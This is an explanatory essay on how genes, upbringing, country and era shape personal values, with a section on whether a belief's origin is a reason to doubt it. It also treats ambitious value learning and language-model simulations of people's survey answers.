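Only basic values have a figure in every column, and those figures come from groups as different as German children, migrants across Europe and young adults. A row can also combine related but distinct measures. In Mizoram, tolerance meant warmth towards foreigners and acceptance of a relative's marriage outside the group. In the American panel, it meant letting atheists, gay people and Muslim clerics make speeches, teach in colleges and have their books in libraries.

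### Small effects of the home, large effects of the country

Twin studies attribute only a few per cent of the differences in ideology and basic values to the home, yet migrants' values closely follow those of the country they live in. These findings can both be true because twin and adoption studies compare homes within one society, while migration studies compare societies.

Suppose that the importance of security averages 3 in Oslo and 4.5 in Manila. Within each city, scores have a variance of 1, of which genes account for .40, homes for .04 and everything else for .56. (All these numbers are invented, and the example assumes that genes play no part in the gap between the cities.) The effect of the home then has a standard deviation of √.04 = .2. If the nurse from Oslo had grown up in a home that encouraged concern for security more than 95 per cent of Oslo's homes do, instead of in an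 average one, her score would be

1.64 × .2 = .33

points higher. If she had grown up in an average home in Manila, it would be 1.5 points higher, more than four times as much. A twin study in either city would still put C at .04, because every pair in the study grew up in the same city.

Now suppose researchers pool equal numbers of twins from both cities. Each city's average is .75 away from the joint average, which adds .75² = .5625 to the variance and brings the total to 1.5625. Twins who grow up together share a city as well as a home, so the pooled study would give

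C = (.04 + .5625)/1.5625 = .39

and a heritability of .40/1.5625 = .26. No home has become more influential and no gene less so. The researchers have only included a difference that each separate study left out.

If the nurse's parents had emigrated from Manila and raised her in Oslo, she would have kept only part of the 1.5-point gap. With the coefficient that Luttmer and Singhal found for views on redistribution among migrants' children, her score would be .23 × 1.5 = .35 points higher than that of an otherwise similar child of Norwegians. An unusually security-minded Oslo home would have about the same effect, and growing up in Manila would have a much larger one.

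Parents could still be responsible for the gap between the cities. If nearly all parents in Manila taught their children to put security first, and almost no parents in Oslo did, a twin study in either city would not detect their influence.

The difference between the effects of home and country also looks bigger than it is, because researchers usually report the two on different scales. Country of residence had a coefficient of .91 for migrants' conservation scores, but it accounted for 14 per cent of the variation between individual migrants. For self-enhancement it accounted for 5 per cent, less than the 8 per cent that the shared home environment explained, on average, in German children. Some of the effect of residence may also be due to migrants choosing countries whose values they already share.

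### Stable, yet dependent on upbringing

A retest correlation between two points in adulthood doesn't measure the effect of anything that happened before the first. For example, if linguists ranked a group of adults by the strength of their Glasgow accents at 30 and again at 60, the two rankings would be much the same, yet any of those adults would have sounded Australian after a childhood in Sydney.

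The stable part of ω includes everything that made people differ before the first interview, from their genes to their schooling and, in older people, their marriages and careers. Edelmann and colleagues infer from the low values of ω that sociologists should look to early life to explain why adults differ. That is reasonable, but a panel study can't separate the effects of early experience from those of genes. Party and ideology both have a low ω in American adults (.07 and .08), but studies of twin families suggest that party comes largely from the home and ideology largely from genes, at least in men.

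Changes between generations are further evidence that lasting views can be contingent. Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972 over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the survey's organisers dropped the question. When opinion changes mainly because younger people replace older ones who die, individuals keep their views for life, but those views depend on when they were born. Kiley and Vaisey think opinion on legalising marijuana has changed mostly this way. Someone who has steadily opposed legalisation since 1970 might well have supported it just as steadily if born forty years later.

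If people's values stay stable in one environment, that doesn't show how they would respond to a new one. Americans' confidence in the executive branch looked settled when Barack Obama was president throughout the panel, with φ at .57. It looked much less settled in the panel where the presidency changed hands between the first and second interviews, with φ at .95. People's answers had been steady partly because they were judging the same government each time.

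Edelmann and colleagues leave open whether adults seldom meet situations that would change them, or meet such situations and resist. Migrants can help distinguish these explanations because they certainly met a new situation. In Mizoram, the offer of a job abroad changed attitudes by a third of a standard deviation, which suggests that attitudes are often stable because nothing disturbs them. Basic values seem more resistant. Only self-direction and power changed significantly in the Polish migrants after they reached Britain, and the Ingrian Finns' changes had begun to fade within two years. Age complicates this comparison, since the Mizo participants were mostly in their early twenties and the Ingrian Finns were 43 on average.

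### Whether parents shape values beyond their genes

The study designs produce the most conflicting results about parents' influence. In the German twin families, parents' influence beyond their genes accounted for, on average, 1 per cent of the differences in children's values. In Minnesota, adoptive parents still influenced the political orientation and egalitarianism of children who were over 30.

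Part of the disagreement is about how to express the same small effect. Kandler and colleagues found parental influence on some values. For security, the effect was .10 for mothers and .13 for fathers, in standard deviations of the child's score for each standard deviation of the parent's. Adoption researchers who found correlations of that size would report that parents matter. But when squared and combined, the two effects explain only about 4 per cent of the differences between children on this value. The estimate of parental influence was zero for conformity, achievement, hedonism and stimulation, and the average share explained across all eight values was 1 per cent.

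The results depend more on what researchers measure. In the American twin families, the home mattered far more for party identification than for ideology. Neither age nor sample can explain that contrast, because both figures came from the same people. A general priority such as benevolence is also harder to copy than a party label, because a child has to infer it from what the parents do.

Age probably matters as well. Parents' influence on values may rise and then fall, as the home's influence on political attitudes did, growing between the ages of 9 and 17 and shrinking after people moved out. A steady decline wouldn't explain why adults over 30 in Minnesota showed more parental influence than nine-year-olds living at home in Germany. Kandler and colleagues cite the view that children start to form their own goals and values only at about seven or eight, so parents may have had little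 time to influence them by nine. Priorities also still shift considerably between 15 and 18, so a nine-year-old's answers are a weak guide to the values that child will hold as an adult.

The samples explain less of the difference in results. Kandler and colleagues classed 90 per cent of their families as middle or upper middle class and the rest as lower middle class, so the study could have missed an effect of growing up poor. But adoptive families are seldom among the poorest either, and the Minnesota researchers still found parental influence.

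The measure used is therefore the best-supported explanation, and age is a plausible second. For basic values, there is little evidence on either side. None of the adoption studies described above used Schwartz's questionnaire. The German twin study did, but it tested the children long before their priorities had settled.

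## Whether learning where a value came from is a reason to doubt it

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill describes people who have little confidence in their own judgement but complete confidence in that of their church, party or class, and who are untroubled that accident decided which group they trust. The same causes that made a man an Anglican in London, Mill says, would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Studies of twins, adoptees and migrants support part of this claim. People's denomination depends largely on the home they grew up in, and their views of gender roles depend partly on the country they grew up in. Someone who learns this about one of their own views might wonder whether to keep it.

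Mill thought people could be confident in a view if they had left it open to everyone's objections and it had survived them, so he did not conclude that the Churchman should give up his faith. But people on both sides of a dispute can have good answers to the objections, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen found. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), he recalls choosing Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961 because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate analytic truths, which are true because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic ones, whose truth depends on more than that. He worked hard at the arguments against this distinction by Harvard's W. V. Quine and rejected them, but most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard sided with Quine. Cohen concluded that in some sense he believed in the distinction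 because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

He had the same worry about politics. He grew up in a communist home in Montreal and became an uncompromising egalitarian. If he discovered an identical twin from a politically moderate home who tolerated some inequality, Cohen says, he would become less confident, even if the twin had no argument that was new to him. The twin doesn't have to exist, because a plausible story about one should be just as troubling. (Jack Yufe, who was sure he would have taken Oskar's place if their parents had switched them, had a real one.)

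The argument behind this worry can be put in five steps:

1. I hold this view rather than a rival one because of my upbringing.
2. My upbringing did not give me better grounds for my view than other people's upbringing gave them for the rival view.
3. If I can't justifiably believe that my grounds are better than theirs, I lack good reason to hold my view rather than the rival one.
4. If I know that I lack such a reason, I should hold my view less firmly.
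5. Therefore, I should hold my view less firmly.

Cohen himself draws the stronger conclusion that people who keep such beliefs are to that extent irrational. He wasn't sure his argument was sound, but he found it hard to see what was wrong with it. Boot's *Paradoxes of Conviction*, which discusses Cohen's chapter of the same title, contrasts him with the political philosopher Brian Barry, who thought that awareness of such influences should make people uncertain whether their beliefs are true. Barry's view is closer to step 5.

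Premise 2 is false for many beliefs. Someone brought up to think the earth is flat might still think so, but this needn't trouble people who believe it is round, because the evidence for that is overwhelming. The premise is harder to deny in religion and politics. Many Catholics would admit that Presbyterians have grounds as good as their own. It doesn't help Cohen that Oxford gave him an especially deep case for the distinction, because Harvard presumably gave its students an equally deep case against it.

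Cohen supports premise 1 with statistics showing that children tend to share their parents' beliefs. Twin and adoption studies weaken this support because such resemblance can be genetic, and much of the resemblance in ideology seems to be. His own example, egalitarianism, has better support, since among the Minnesota adoptees it depended partly on their adoptive parents.

### Whether disagreement is the real worry

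The cause of a belief can also be a reason to hold it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of someone who thinks a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and supports it. Cohen's time at Oxford explains his belief without supporting it, but this alone doesn't count against the belief, because his arguments may still be good.

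Vavova (2016) reports in *Irrelevant Influences* that White thinks a belief's origin is worrying only when it provides some other reason for doubt, such as disagreement. White tests this by imagining that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any such students would reject the analytic-synthetic distinction, which he accepts. Cohen should still worry, although no students disagree with him. White explains that the worry still comes from disagreement, because intelligent people at Harvard can make a strong case against the distinction.

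If White is right, research on twins and migrants gives people less reason to doubt their values than it seems to. A Norwegian who believes that husbands and wives should share paid work equally already knows that many people in other countries disagree. Learning that she would probably have agreed with them if she had grown up there gives her little further reason to doubt her own view.

Vavova replies that a belief's origin can be worrying even if nobody disagrees. Suppose a dictator has brainwashed an entire population. A citizen who found out would have good reason to doubt what the dictator had taught, even though everyone she knew believed it. White could say that someone might have disagreed, but that is true of every belief, even the belief that the earth is round. Vavova therefore treats disagreement and suspicious origins as two separate kinds of evidence that a person has made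 a mistake. The brainwashing case seems to refute the claim that only disagreement matters.

### Questions on which the evidence permits several views

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends two religious friends who worried that their communities had caused their faith. The defence relies on permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. For example, palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems wrong to call most of them irrational. They may weigh the evidence by different standards, one caring more about a theory's simplicity and another about how much it explains.

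A woman from a religious community might believe in God after long thought, even though she would have become an atheist elsewhere on the same evidence. She might worry that her belief is irrational or that it is false. If the evidence permits both views, her belief would have been rational either way, so she needn't worry that it is irrational.

The woman's belief in God may still be false, but Schoenfield argues that this is no reason to give it up. A perfectly rational man who considered the arguments alone in a cave, free from any community's influence, might also come to believe in God. If he set aside his own reasoning and remembered that atheism is equally rational, he would have no reason to expect that he had picked the true view. A rule that required the woman to give up her belief for this reason would require the same of him. It would forbid firm views on every question where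 the evidence permits more than one, whatever their origin.

This defence has an odd consequence. Schoenfield thinks people should refuse a pill that would swap their standards of reasoning for different but equally rational ones, because they expect their present standards to lead them to the truth more often. But someone who learns she took the pill years ago needn't worry, because she now trusts the standards it gave her. By the same logic, a woman could reasonably refuse to move to a country that would make her care less about equality, and then reasonably not mind the change once she lived there.

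Vavova objects that people can violate their own standards, for example through bias or wishful thinking, and that where a belief came from can be evidence that this has happened. Schoenfield accepts this and is therefore less sure about Cohen than about the religious woman. Beliefs from early childhood probably fit the rest of what a person thinks, because the rest developed around them. Cohen was already an adult with his own standards when he went to Oxford, and what he learned there may conflict with them.

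The defence also works only if the evidence permits both views, as Schoenfield assumes it does about God's existence. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* argues that permissivism cannot easily explain the scale of philosophical disputes, which often have three or more sides. It is easier to accept that the evidence permits both theism and atheism than that it permits every religion.

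### Reasons to distrust a particular upbringing

Vavova offers a test for when an origin matters, based on an imaginary experiment. A participant watches a short video, reads data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell her that half of the participants saw a version of the video with hidden images that pushed them towards one reading of the data, but they won't say which version she saw.

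Suppose that half of the people who share her conclusion saw the hidden images, that these people are right 50 per cent of the time, and that the others are right 90 per cent of the time (all three numbers are invented). Her confidence should then be

(.5 × .5) + (.5 × .9) = .70

rather than .90. She can't restore it by rereading the data and finding them convincing, because they would also seem convincing if she had seen the images. The experimenter has no such problem. Someone might conceivably have shown her hidden images too, but she has no evidence that anyone did.

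Vavova concludes from cases like this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. A stricter rule would require people to revise a belief unless they had independent reason to think they were *not* mistaken. White suspects that a demand of this kind leads to general scepticism, since nobody can prove, without relying on any of their own beliefs, that they aren't, say, a brain in a vat. Vavova's rule avoids this because it requires revision only when there is evidence of error.

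Cohen regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy, but their students came away with opposite beliefs about the analytic-synthetic distinction. If there is a fact of the matter, one group is wrong, and he has no independent evidence about which. Vavova concludes that he should become less confident. He could keep his confidence if he had reason to think that Harvard's Quine was charismatic and Oxford's leading philosopher, A. J. Ayer, was a bore, because Harvard's students would then be more likely to have followed their teacher uncritically.

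The problem gets worse with more rival views. Cohen imagines identical sisters who grew up apart as a Presbyterian, a Catholic, a Jew and an atheist. At most one can be right on every point where they disagree. If their grounds are equally good, an outsider should give each at most a one in four chance of being right on all those points.

The rule's requirements are less clear when someone's deepest values are in question. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left to judge with, so the rule doesn't require him to revise his beliefs. This prevents general scepticism, but it also exempts the people whose upbringing shaped them most thoroughly. A fanatic who had learned to judge everything by one doctrine would have no independent reason to doubt it, while someone with a more varied education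 might have several.

Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from gives someone reason to look into it further but does not justify giving it up.

### From beliefs to values

The five-step argument requires a view that conflicts with one's own, and people can have different values without holding conflicting views. If the nurse from Oslo puts security first and her brother puts excitement first, neither has to think the other is wrong. Cohen takes a similar example from Barry, in which two theatregoers agree about a play's merits and faults but weigh them differently. Cohen thinks it would be peculiar for them to go on disagreeing once they attribute the difference to their backgrounds. That is plausible if each claims that the play is good or bad, but not if each is only saying how much they enjoyed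 it. Likewise, the argument applies to the nurse only if she thinks other people should put security first too.

If she does think so, the argument's strength depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that there are facts about what people should value, whatever anyone thinks. On that view, the argument applies to moral convictions much as it does to other beliefs. Many Americans who would reject a law against interracial marriage today might have supported one if they had been born early enough. Defenders of such laws relied on false claims about race, so a realist can answer as the believer in a round earth does, by pointing to an independent reason to distrust the older upbringing. Such a reason is harder to find when people disagree about how much inequality to tolerate, since both sides may have their facts right. On questions like that, a realist who follows Vavova should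 often become less confident.

Expressivists hold that calling cruelty wrong expresses disapproval rather than describing a fact. Disapproval can't be inaccurate in the way a belief can, so its origin can't be evidence that it is inaccurate. But people can object to how they came by an attitude. A man who learns that his dislike of foreigners came from propaganda may resent the manipulation and try to overcome the dislike. His reason for doubt is another of his values, such as honesty, which also has a history. Critics point out that people sometimes wonder whether their deepest moral views are mistaken, which is puzzling if there is no fact to be mistaken about. One expressivist answer is that they are wondering whether they would keep the attitude if they knew more and thought more clearly. On this account, the origin of an attitude matters when it suggests that they wouldn't.

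Some constructivists think a person has reason to value whatever follows from their own standpoint, once they have corrected their factual errors and made their values consistent. Upbringing helps create that standpoint, so it can't discredit everything in it. On this view, a single value is mistaken if it conflicts with the rest. Schoenfield's point about early and late beliefs then applies to values too. A value that a person took from new colleagues at thirty is more likely to conflict with their other values than one from childhood, so it is more worth checking. The drawback is that a perfectly consistent racist would be making no mistake. Kantian constructivists try to avoid this by arguing that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to respecting other people, whatever their parents or country taught them.

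### Moral convictions and personal attachments

The nurse may love Oslo and know that she would have loved Manila instead if she had grown up there. Few people would say that she should therefore love Oslo less. She can love Oslo without thinking that it is better than Manila or that people who prefer Manila are mistaken. But someone who thinks inequality is unjust has to think that its defenders are wrong, because a moral conviction is about how other people should live or be treated. Cohen makes a similar distinction when he says that tracing our feelings to our past is less unsettling than tracing our beliefs to it, because beliefs raise questions about rationality.

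The history of an attachment can also be a reason for it. The nurse can give growing up in Oslo as a reason for loving the city, but Cohen could not sensibly have given his parents' communism as a reason why inequality was unjust.

However, attachments often come with convictions. Oskar Stöhr could love Germany without having to defend it to his brother, but his opinion about who was responsible for the Second World War could be false. Convictions can also matter to people in the way attachments do. Cohen suspects that if people gave up every religious and strongly political belief, most would lose what gives their lives direction. That may be a good reason to keep a conviction, but it isn't evidence that the conviction is true.

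The values on Schwartz's list can be either preferences or convictions. One person who values tradition may enjoy her family's customs, while another thinks everyone should obey religious rules. Schwartz's questionnaire doesn't distinguish between these, so finding that how much people value tradition depends on their country doesn't settle whether anyone should doubt that value. Views on redistribution and gender roles are more clearly convictions, because they concern how a society should treat people. They also varied with country in the studies of migrants, so the argument applies most directly to them.

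### Values with heritable origins

A genetic inclination towards conservatism is not evidence that conservatism is right, even if a heritable value may seem more truly a person's own than one that came from parents or teachers. People choose their genes no more than they choose their parents, and Vavova counts genes among the influences that can have no bearing on whether a belief is true. The argument therefore still applies to a conservative who learns that upbringing explains little of the difference in people's ideology. He can replace "my upbringing" in the first two premises with "my genes and upbringing", and the rest follows as before.

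Siblings can be a clearer case than Cohen's philosophers. Schoenfield discusses the suggestion that people who seem to disagree on the same evidence have had different evidence over their lives. This is less likely to fully explain a disagreement between a brother and sister who grew up hearing the same arguments. If they disagree about crime partly because she inherited a more cautious temperament, her caution may lead her to exaggerate the danger, or his lack of caution may lead him to overlook it. Crime figures could give one of them independent reason to think they are mistaken about the risk, but could not settle how much freedom is worth giving up for safety.

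The sister might not have been the same person with a different genome. Vavova argues that the worry remains even so, because it is about whether a reliable process formed the belief, not what another version of the same person would have thought.

The worry can therefore extend to values that nearly everyone shares. Natural selection may have made people care especially about their own children because those who did left more descendants, whether or not this partiality is morally justified. People would rarely disagree about such a value, and its heritability could be near zero, as it is for the number of arms people have. A low heritability therefore doesn't show that a value's origin isn't genetic.

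## Describing one person's values as a distribution over possible lives

Cohen compared the life he led with a single alternative, graduate study at Harvard. The nurse from Oslo could have had countless other childhoods, and we have no special reason to compare hers only with one in Manila. A fuller description of how contingent her values are would cover all the lives she could have had and show how common each set of values is among them.

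To state this precisely, let g be a person's genes and h a life history: the home, the country, the period and everything else that happens to the person up to some age, say forty. V(g, h) is the set of values that someone with those genes would hold at forty after that history. On Schwartz's list, it consists of ten scores. Each possible history has a weight, w(h), and the weights add up to 1. The share of the distribution with a particular set of values, v, is the total weight of the histories that lead to it:

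P(v) = Σ w(h), over every h for which V(g, h) = v

For a single value such as security, the centre and variance of the distribution are

μ = Σ w(h)V(g, h)  and  σ² = Σ w(h)[V(g, h) − μ]²

The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the nurse's values across her possible lives. If h₀ is the life she actually led, her values are V(g, h₀), one draw from this distribution.

A history h has to include biological accidents as well as events. *Developmental Language Disorder and Psychopathology* explains that twin researchers count random noise in the body's development as part of the non-shared environment. If h left such accidents out, the same genes and history could lead to different values, and V(g, h) would not have a single answer.

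### Which lives count, and for how much

The distribution depends on which parts of the nurse's life stay the same. If she keeps her genes, home, country and era, only things like friends, illnesses and jobs vary. If she keeps only her genes, the distribution also includes a childhood in Manila and one in Oslo in 1900. Neither version is the correct one, because we use them to answer different questions.

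The weights matter just as much. Suppose there are only two histories, a childhood in Oslo that would give her a security score of 3 and a childhood in Manila that would give her 4.5. With equal weights, the centre is 3.75. About twenty times as many people live in the Philippines as in Norway, so weighting by population gives

(1 × 3 + 20 × 4.5)/21 = 4.43

If the weights instead reflect how likely each childhood was when she was born, and a childhood in Manila had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the centre is 3.00. The spread also changes, from .75 with equal weights to .32 with population weights and .05 with these. People could therefore agree on every fact about how childhood affects her and still disagree about the distribution because they chose different weights.

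Weighting possible lives by likelihood also requires choosing a starting date. A childhood in Germany might deserve a weight near one half for Jack Yufe at six months, just before his parents separated, but close to zero for most other babies in Port of Spain that year.

Genes also affect the weights, because they influence what happens to people. An adventurous child is more likely to travel, and travel may change what she values. Twin studies count this as a genetic effect, since her identical twin would probably travel too. To match the twin studies' estimates, the weights have to be w(h | g), the chance of each history for someone with her genes. Giving everyone the same weights would describe a different and rather artificial set of lives.

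### Separated twins as two draws

Identical twins who grow up apart have the same genes and different histories, so they are two draws from one distribution. That is why the correlation between them estimates heritability, as a simple model in *Genetics and educational attainment* shows. It divides a person's score into a genetic part and everything else:

Y = G + U, where G = Σ xⱼβⱼ

Here xⱼ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of a gene variant the person has at place j in the genome, and βⱼ is the effect of each copy. The scores have a variance of 1, and G and U are uncorrelated. The twins score G + U₁ and G + U₂, so if their histories are independent, the correlation between their scores is the variance of G, which is the heritability.

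Heritability is therefore also the correlation between a person's scores in two of their possible lives. If it were 1, the person would have the same score in every life in the distribution. If it were 0, their scores in two possible lives would be no more alike than the scores of two strangers.

Similar homes make the twins' correlation too high. Suppose heritability is .40, homes account for .10 of the variation, and the twins' homes correlate at .32, as the Minnesota homes did in their emphasis on religion. The twins' correlation would then be .40 + (.32 × .10) = .43. The error of .03 is small, but it would be larger if homes mattered more or if the twins' other experiences were also similar.

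In *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, Joseph (2022) objects that the Minnesota team estimated the heritability of IQ directly from the identical twins' correlation and left out the fraternal twins' correlation. Nearly complete figures published after the study ended showed no statistically significant difference between the two correlations. If fraternal twins were just as alike as identical twins, ordinary genetic effects couldn't explain the resemblance, and the twins' histories would probably not be independent. But with so few pairs, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

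### A worked example

In an illustration with round numbers, researchers measure a value on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 within one country. Genes account for .4 of the variance, the home for .1, and everything else for .5, of which .3 is measurement error. The error doesn't count as a difference between possible lives, because misreading a question doesn't change a person's values. That leaves .2 for experience outside the home.

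If the nurse keeps her genes and her country but gets a new home and new experiences, the variance across her possible lives is .1 + .2 = .3, and the spread is √.3, or about .55. If the country varies too, and the averages of different countries have a variance of .25, the total variance is .55 and the spread is √.55, or about .74. The table adds an invented variance of .10 between eras.

| What stays the same | What varies | Variance | Spread |
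|---|---|---|---|
| Genes, home, country, era | Other experience | .20 | .45 |
| Genes, country, era | Home and other experience | .30 | .55 |
| Genes, era | Country, home and other experience | .55 | .74 |
| Genes | Era, country, home and other experience | .65 | .81 |
| Country, era | Genes, home and other experience | .70 | .84 |

The bottom row describes different people in one country rather than one person's possible lives. Across the nurse's possible lives in Norway, values would vary about two thirds as much as they do among actual Norwegians (.55/.84). If the distribution follows a bell curve, the values in two of those lives picked at random would differ by .62 of a standard deviation on average, or by .84 if the country could vary too.

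The figure of .25 for countries is probably a little high. In Rudnev's study of migrants in Europe, country of birth and country of residence together accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in conservation and 7 per cent in self-enhancement. On the scale used here, those shares correspond to variances of .16/.84 = .19 and .07/.93 = .08, which would give spreads of .70 and .61. Some of that variation could be due to migrants choosing countries that suited them.

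Suppose the nurse scores one standard deviation above the Norwegian average for security. Part of her high score probably comes from her genes, which she would have in every life, and the rest from her upbringing, her experiences and measurement error. With a heritability of .4, the best estimate of the centre of her Norwegian lives is therefore only .4 standard deviations above the average. If everything follows a bell curve, security would matter less to her than it does now in about two thirds of those lives. The share is larger for more unusually strong values, reaching about four fifths for someone who scores two standard deviations above average.

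### What the data leave out

The variance of .3 is an average over the population. Half of all people might have a variance of .04 (a spread of .20) and the other half a variance of .56 (a spread of .75). The average would still be .3, and the correlation between separated twins would still be .4. So the nurse's values might be much the same after almost any Norwegian childhood, or they might depend heavily on the particular childhood.

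An identical twin hardly helps to settle this. Two twins give two draws from the distribution, which is enough to estimate its spread, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. Geneticists can get further by pooling many pairs and testing whether twins with certain gene variants differ from each other more than other twins do. *Genetics of monozygotic twins reveals the impact of environmental sensitivity* did this with 10,896 identical pairs and found 13 significant associations, including one between depression and genes involved in reactions to stress. Common variants explained between 0 and 18 per cent of the variation in twin differences, depending on the trait, though these estimates were imprecise. The traits were psychiatric symptoms, neuroticism and wellbeing, so the study gives no direct evidence about values, but it would be surprising if people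 differed in sensitivity only for those traits.

The worked example also assumes that a change of country would affect everyone equally. But *Genetics and educational attainment* notes that the effect of a gene variant, βⱼ, can vary with time and place. Two women might both score 3 for security after growing up in Oslo, but 4 and 5 after growing up in Manila, because of a genetic difference that matters only there. Twin studies in Oslo would not detect it. Such interactions do occur, at least for behaviour. In Sweden, the adoptive home made more difference to whether people voted if their birth mothers had not voted.

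Some possible lives are also missing from every sample. Adoption agencies reject the worst homes, and no study has followed large numbers of identical twins with one raised in Oslo and the other in Manila. Nor can any sample yet include people who will grow up in 2090. To include these lives, researchers would have to extrapolate from lives people have led, and they couldn't check whether the same pattern holds.

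### Harsanyi's shared preferences and Broome's objection

The economist John Harsanyi used a function much like V(g, h) to argue that people's wellbeing can be compared. Broome (1993) reconstructs the argument in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. Let x be the conditions someone might live in, and φ everything that causes the person's preferences, including biology and past experience. The utility function u(x; φ) needs no label for the individual, because anyone with the same φ would have the same preferences. In V(g, h), g and h together correspond to φ.

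Harsanyi then considered preferences about whole lives, including the character a person would have in each. He argued that these preferences have causes too, so a single function describes everyone's. He concluded that everyone fundamentally has the same preferences about lives, and that we could use them to judge whether one person is better off than another.

Broome accepts that there could be one function for everyone but denies that it represents one set of preferences. The function gives a separate ranking of lives for each φ and doesn't rank the causes themselves. Suppose a person's taste for comfort, c, over excitement, e, grows with age, t:

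U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Dividing by t/100 gives another function that ranks comfort and excitement in exactly the same way at every age:

W = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.85 at age 40 to 3.93 at age 60, while W falls from 9.63 to 6.55. Neither change means the person would prefer to be older or younger.

Broome, for example, prefers being an academic, with an academic's character and income, to being a financial adviser, with an adviser's character and income. He knows that as an adviser he would care less about knowledge and would probably prefer the adviser's life. But he does care about knowledge, and he has to compare the two lives using the values he has. He doubts that either he or the adviser must be irrational or badly informed.

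So V(g, h) could show what the nurse would value after a childhood in Manila, but not whether she would prefer that childhood or whether the resulting values are better. Averaging over lives creates another problem, because the result depends on how each life's ratings are scaled. Suppose that after growing up in Oslo she would rate moving abroad for work at 1 and staying near her family at 0, and after growing up in Manila she would rate them the reverse. With equal weights, both options average .5. If we multiply the Manila ratings by three, they still describe the same preferences, but staying now averages 1.5 and moving .5. Scores from a values questionnaire avoid this problem only if a point means the same thing in both lives.

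### Ambitious value learning

The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a hypothetical experiment that could produce samples from such a distribution. Ambitious value learning is the attempt to infer from people's behaviour a utility function that captures what they care about. An AI that maximised this function could do better for them than they could do for themselves. The post assumes unlimited data and computing power in order to set practical obstacles aside. The data include what a person would do in any simulated environment, with fake memories of the life that led there.

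A commenter objected that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so these simulations would not reveal a single consistent utility function. The post's author suggested keeping the person's real memories and adding only fake ones that start from the present. The real past would then get all the weight and only the future would vary, so the nurse would have grown up in Oslo in every simulation.

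The same commenter proposed learning in two stages. The AI would first find out how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value. They might ask for a safe place to think and talk, with the AI's help but no pressure. The AI would then compute a distribution of future lives that fit these wishes and learn the full utility function only from those lives. Here w(h) depends on what the person wants rather than on how common each life is.

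The author replied that this assumes people make no mistakes about how they want their lives to go, and the commenter agreed that their own views almost certainly contained some. Values might also depend on which moral arguments people happen to hear first. Another participant hoped their values would end up close to what they already considered most important, which amounts to hoping that σ is small. That is plausible for ordinary futures, because adults' values change slowly, but few ordinary futures include years of moral argument with an AI.

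de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes a way to infer things people have never had a chance to show they care about. Many things matter to people only as means to something else, so an AI could work out some of what they want from their other values and their beliefs. Suppose a woman rates having flu at −10 and thinks a vaccine cuts her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. The vaccine is then worth

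(.30 − .10) × 10 = 2

to her. De Font-Reaulx applies this reasoning within one life, but it could also help with some alternative ones. If she had grown up believing that the vaccine did nothing, it would be worth 0 to her, although she would dislike flu just as much. The method can't predict how a different childhood would change what she wants for its own sake, which is what most of Schwartz's values describe.

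### Simulating people from their life stories

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might seem able to estimate V(g, h) directly. Researchers can describe any life to a model and ask how that person would answer a questionnaire. *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025) comes close to the proposal in form. For each simulated year, a program draws a life event, such as a layoff or a major illness, with probabilities that depend on the simulated person's character and current state. A language model then writes the person's response, and the result affects the following years. The weight of a whole history is the product of the yearly probabilities:

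w(h) = p(e₁ | s₀) × p(e₂ | s₁) × p(e₃ | s₂) × …

where eₜ is the event in year t and sₜ is the person's state at the end of it. However, the instructions to the model included research findings, such as how much less likely resilient people are to become depressed after losing a job. The simulated lives therefore partly repeat what the researchers had put in.

Simulations of real people are easier to check. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, updated November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each. A model given only a person's demographic details predicted 60.4 per cent of their answers to General Social Survey questions. With the interview it predicted 69.4 per cent, and with both the interview and other survey answers it predicted 72.8 per cent. The participants gave the same answers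 two weeks later 79.5 per cent of the time.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much weaker results when they asked new questions in 19 studies. Their models had each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the simulated and real answers was .20, compared with .15 when the models had only demographic details. This correlation measures how well a model predicts who will score higher than whom. A model that can't predict this can still get many answers right by giving the most common one.

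For *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues interviewed 92 residents of an urban community about their lives and local issues such as parking and the cost of installing lifts. Adding the life stories to the prompts raised 18 models' accuracy in predicting residents' answers by an average of 5.6 percentage points, but accuracy levelled off near 50 per cent even with the best prompts, and larger models did no better than medium-sized ones. The stories also covered the residents' personal values, so a model could predict some answers from what people said they cared about, without working out how their lives had shaped those values. Even a perfect simulation of this kind would give only the person's actual values, V(g, h₀), which a researcher can find out by asking, and not the values V(g, h) they would have had after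 any other life.

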